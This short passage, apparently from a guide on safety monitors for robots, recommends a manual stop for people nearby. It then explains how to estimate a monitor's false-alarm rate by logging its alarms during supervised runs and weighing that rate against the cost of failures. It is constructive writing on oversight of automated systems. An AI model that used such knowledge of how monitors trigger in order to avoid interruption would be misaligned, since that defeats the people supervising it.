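6. Give people nearby a way to stop the robot safely without waiting for an alarm, because a robot that competently does the wrong task may never set one off.

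Nobody will know most of these probabilities precisely at first. A cautious way to begin is to have the monitor record its alarms without acting on them while a person supervises the robot. If the monitor would have interrupted 12 of 300 successful runs, its false-alarm rate is about 4%. Using the figures from the earlier example, that rate is too high for resetting a robot that moves carrots, but well within the limit for a robot whose failures cause damage worth five resets.
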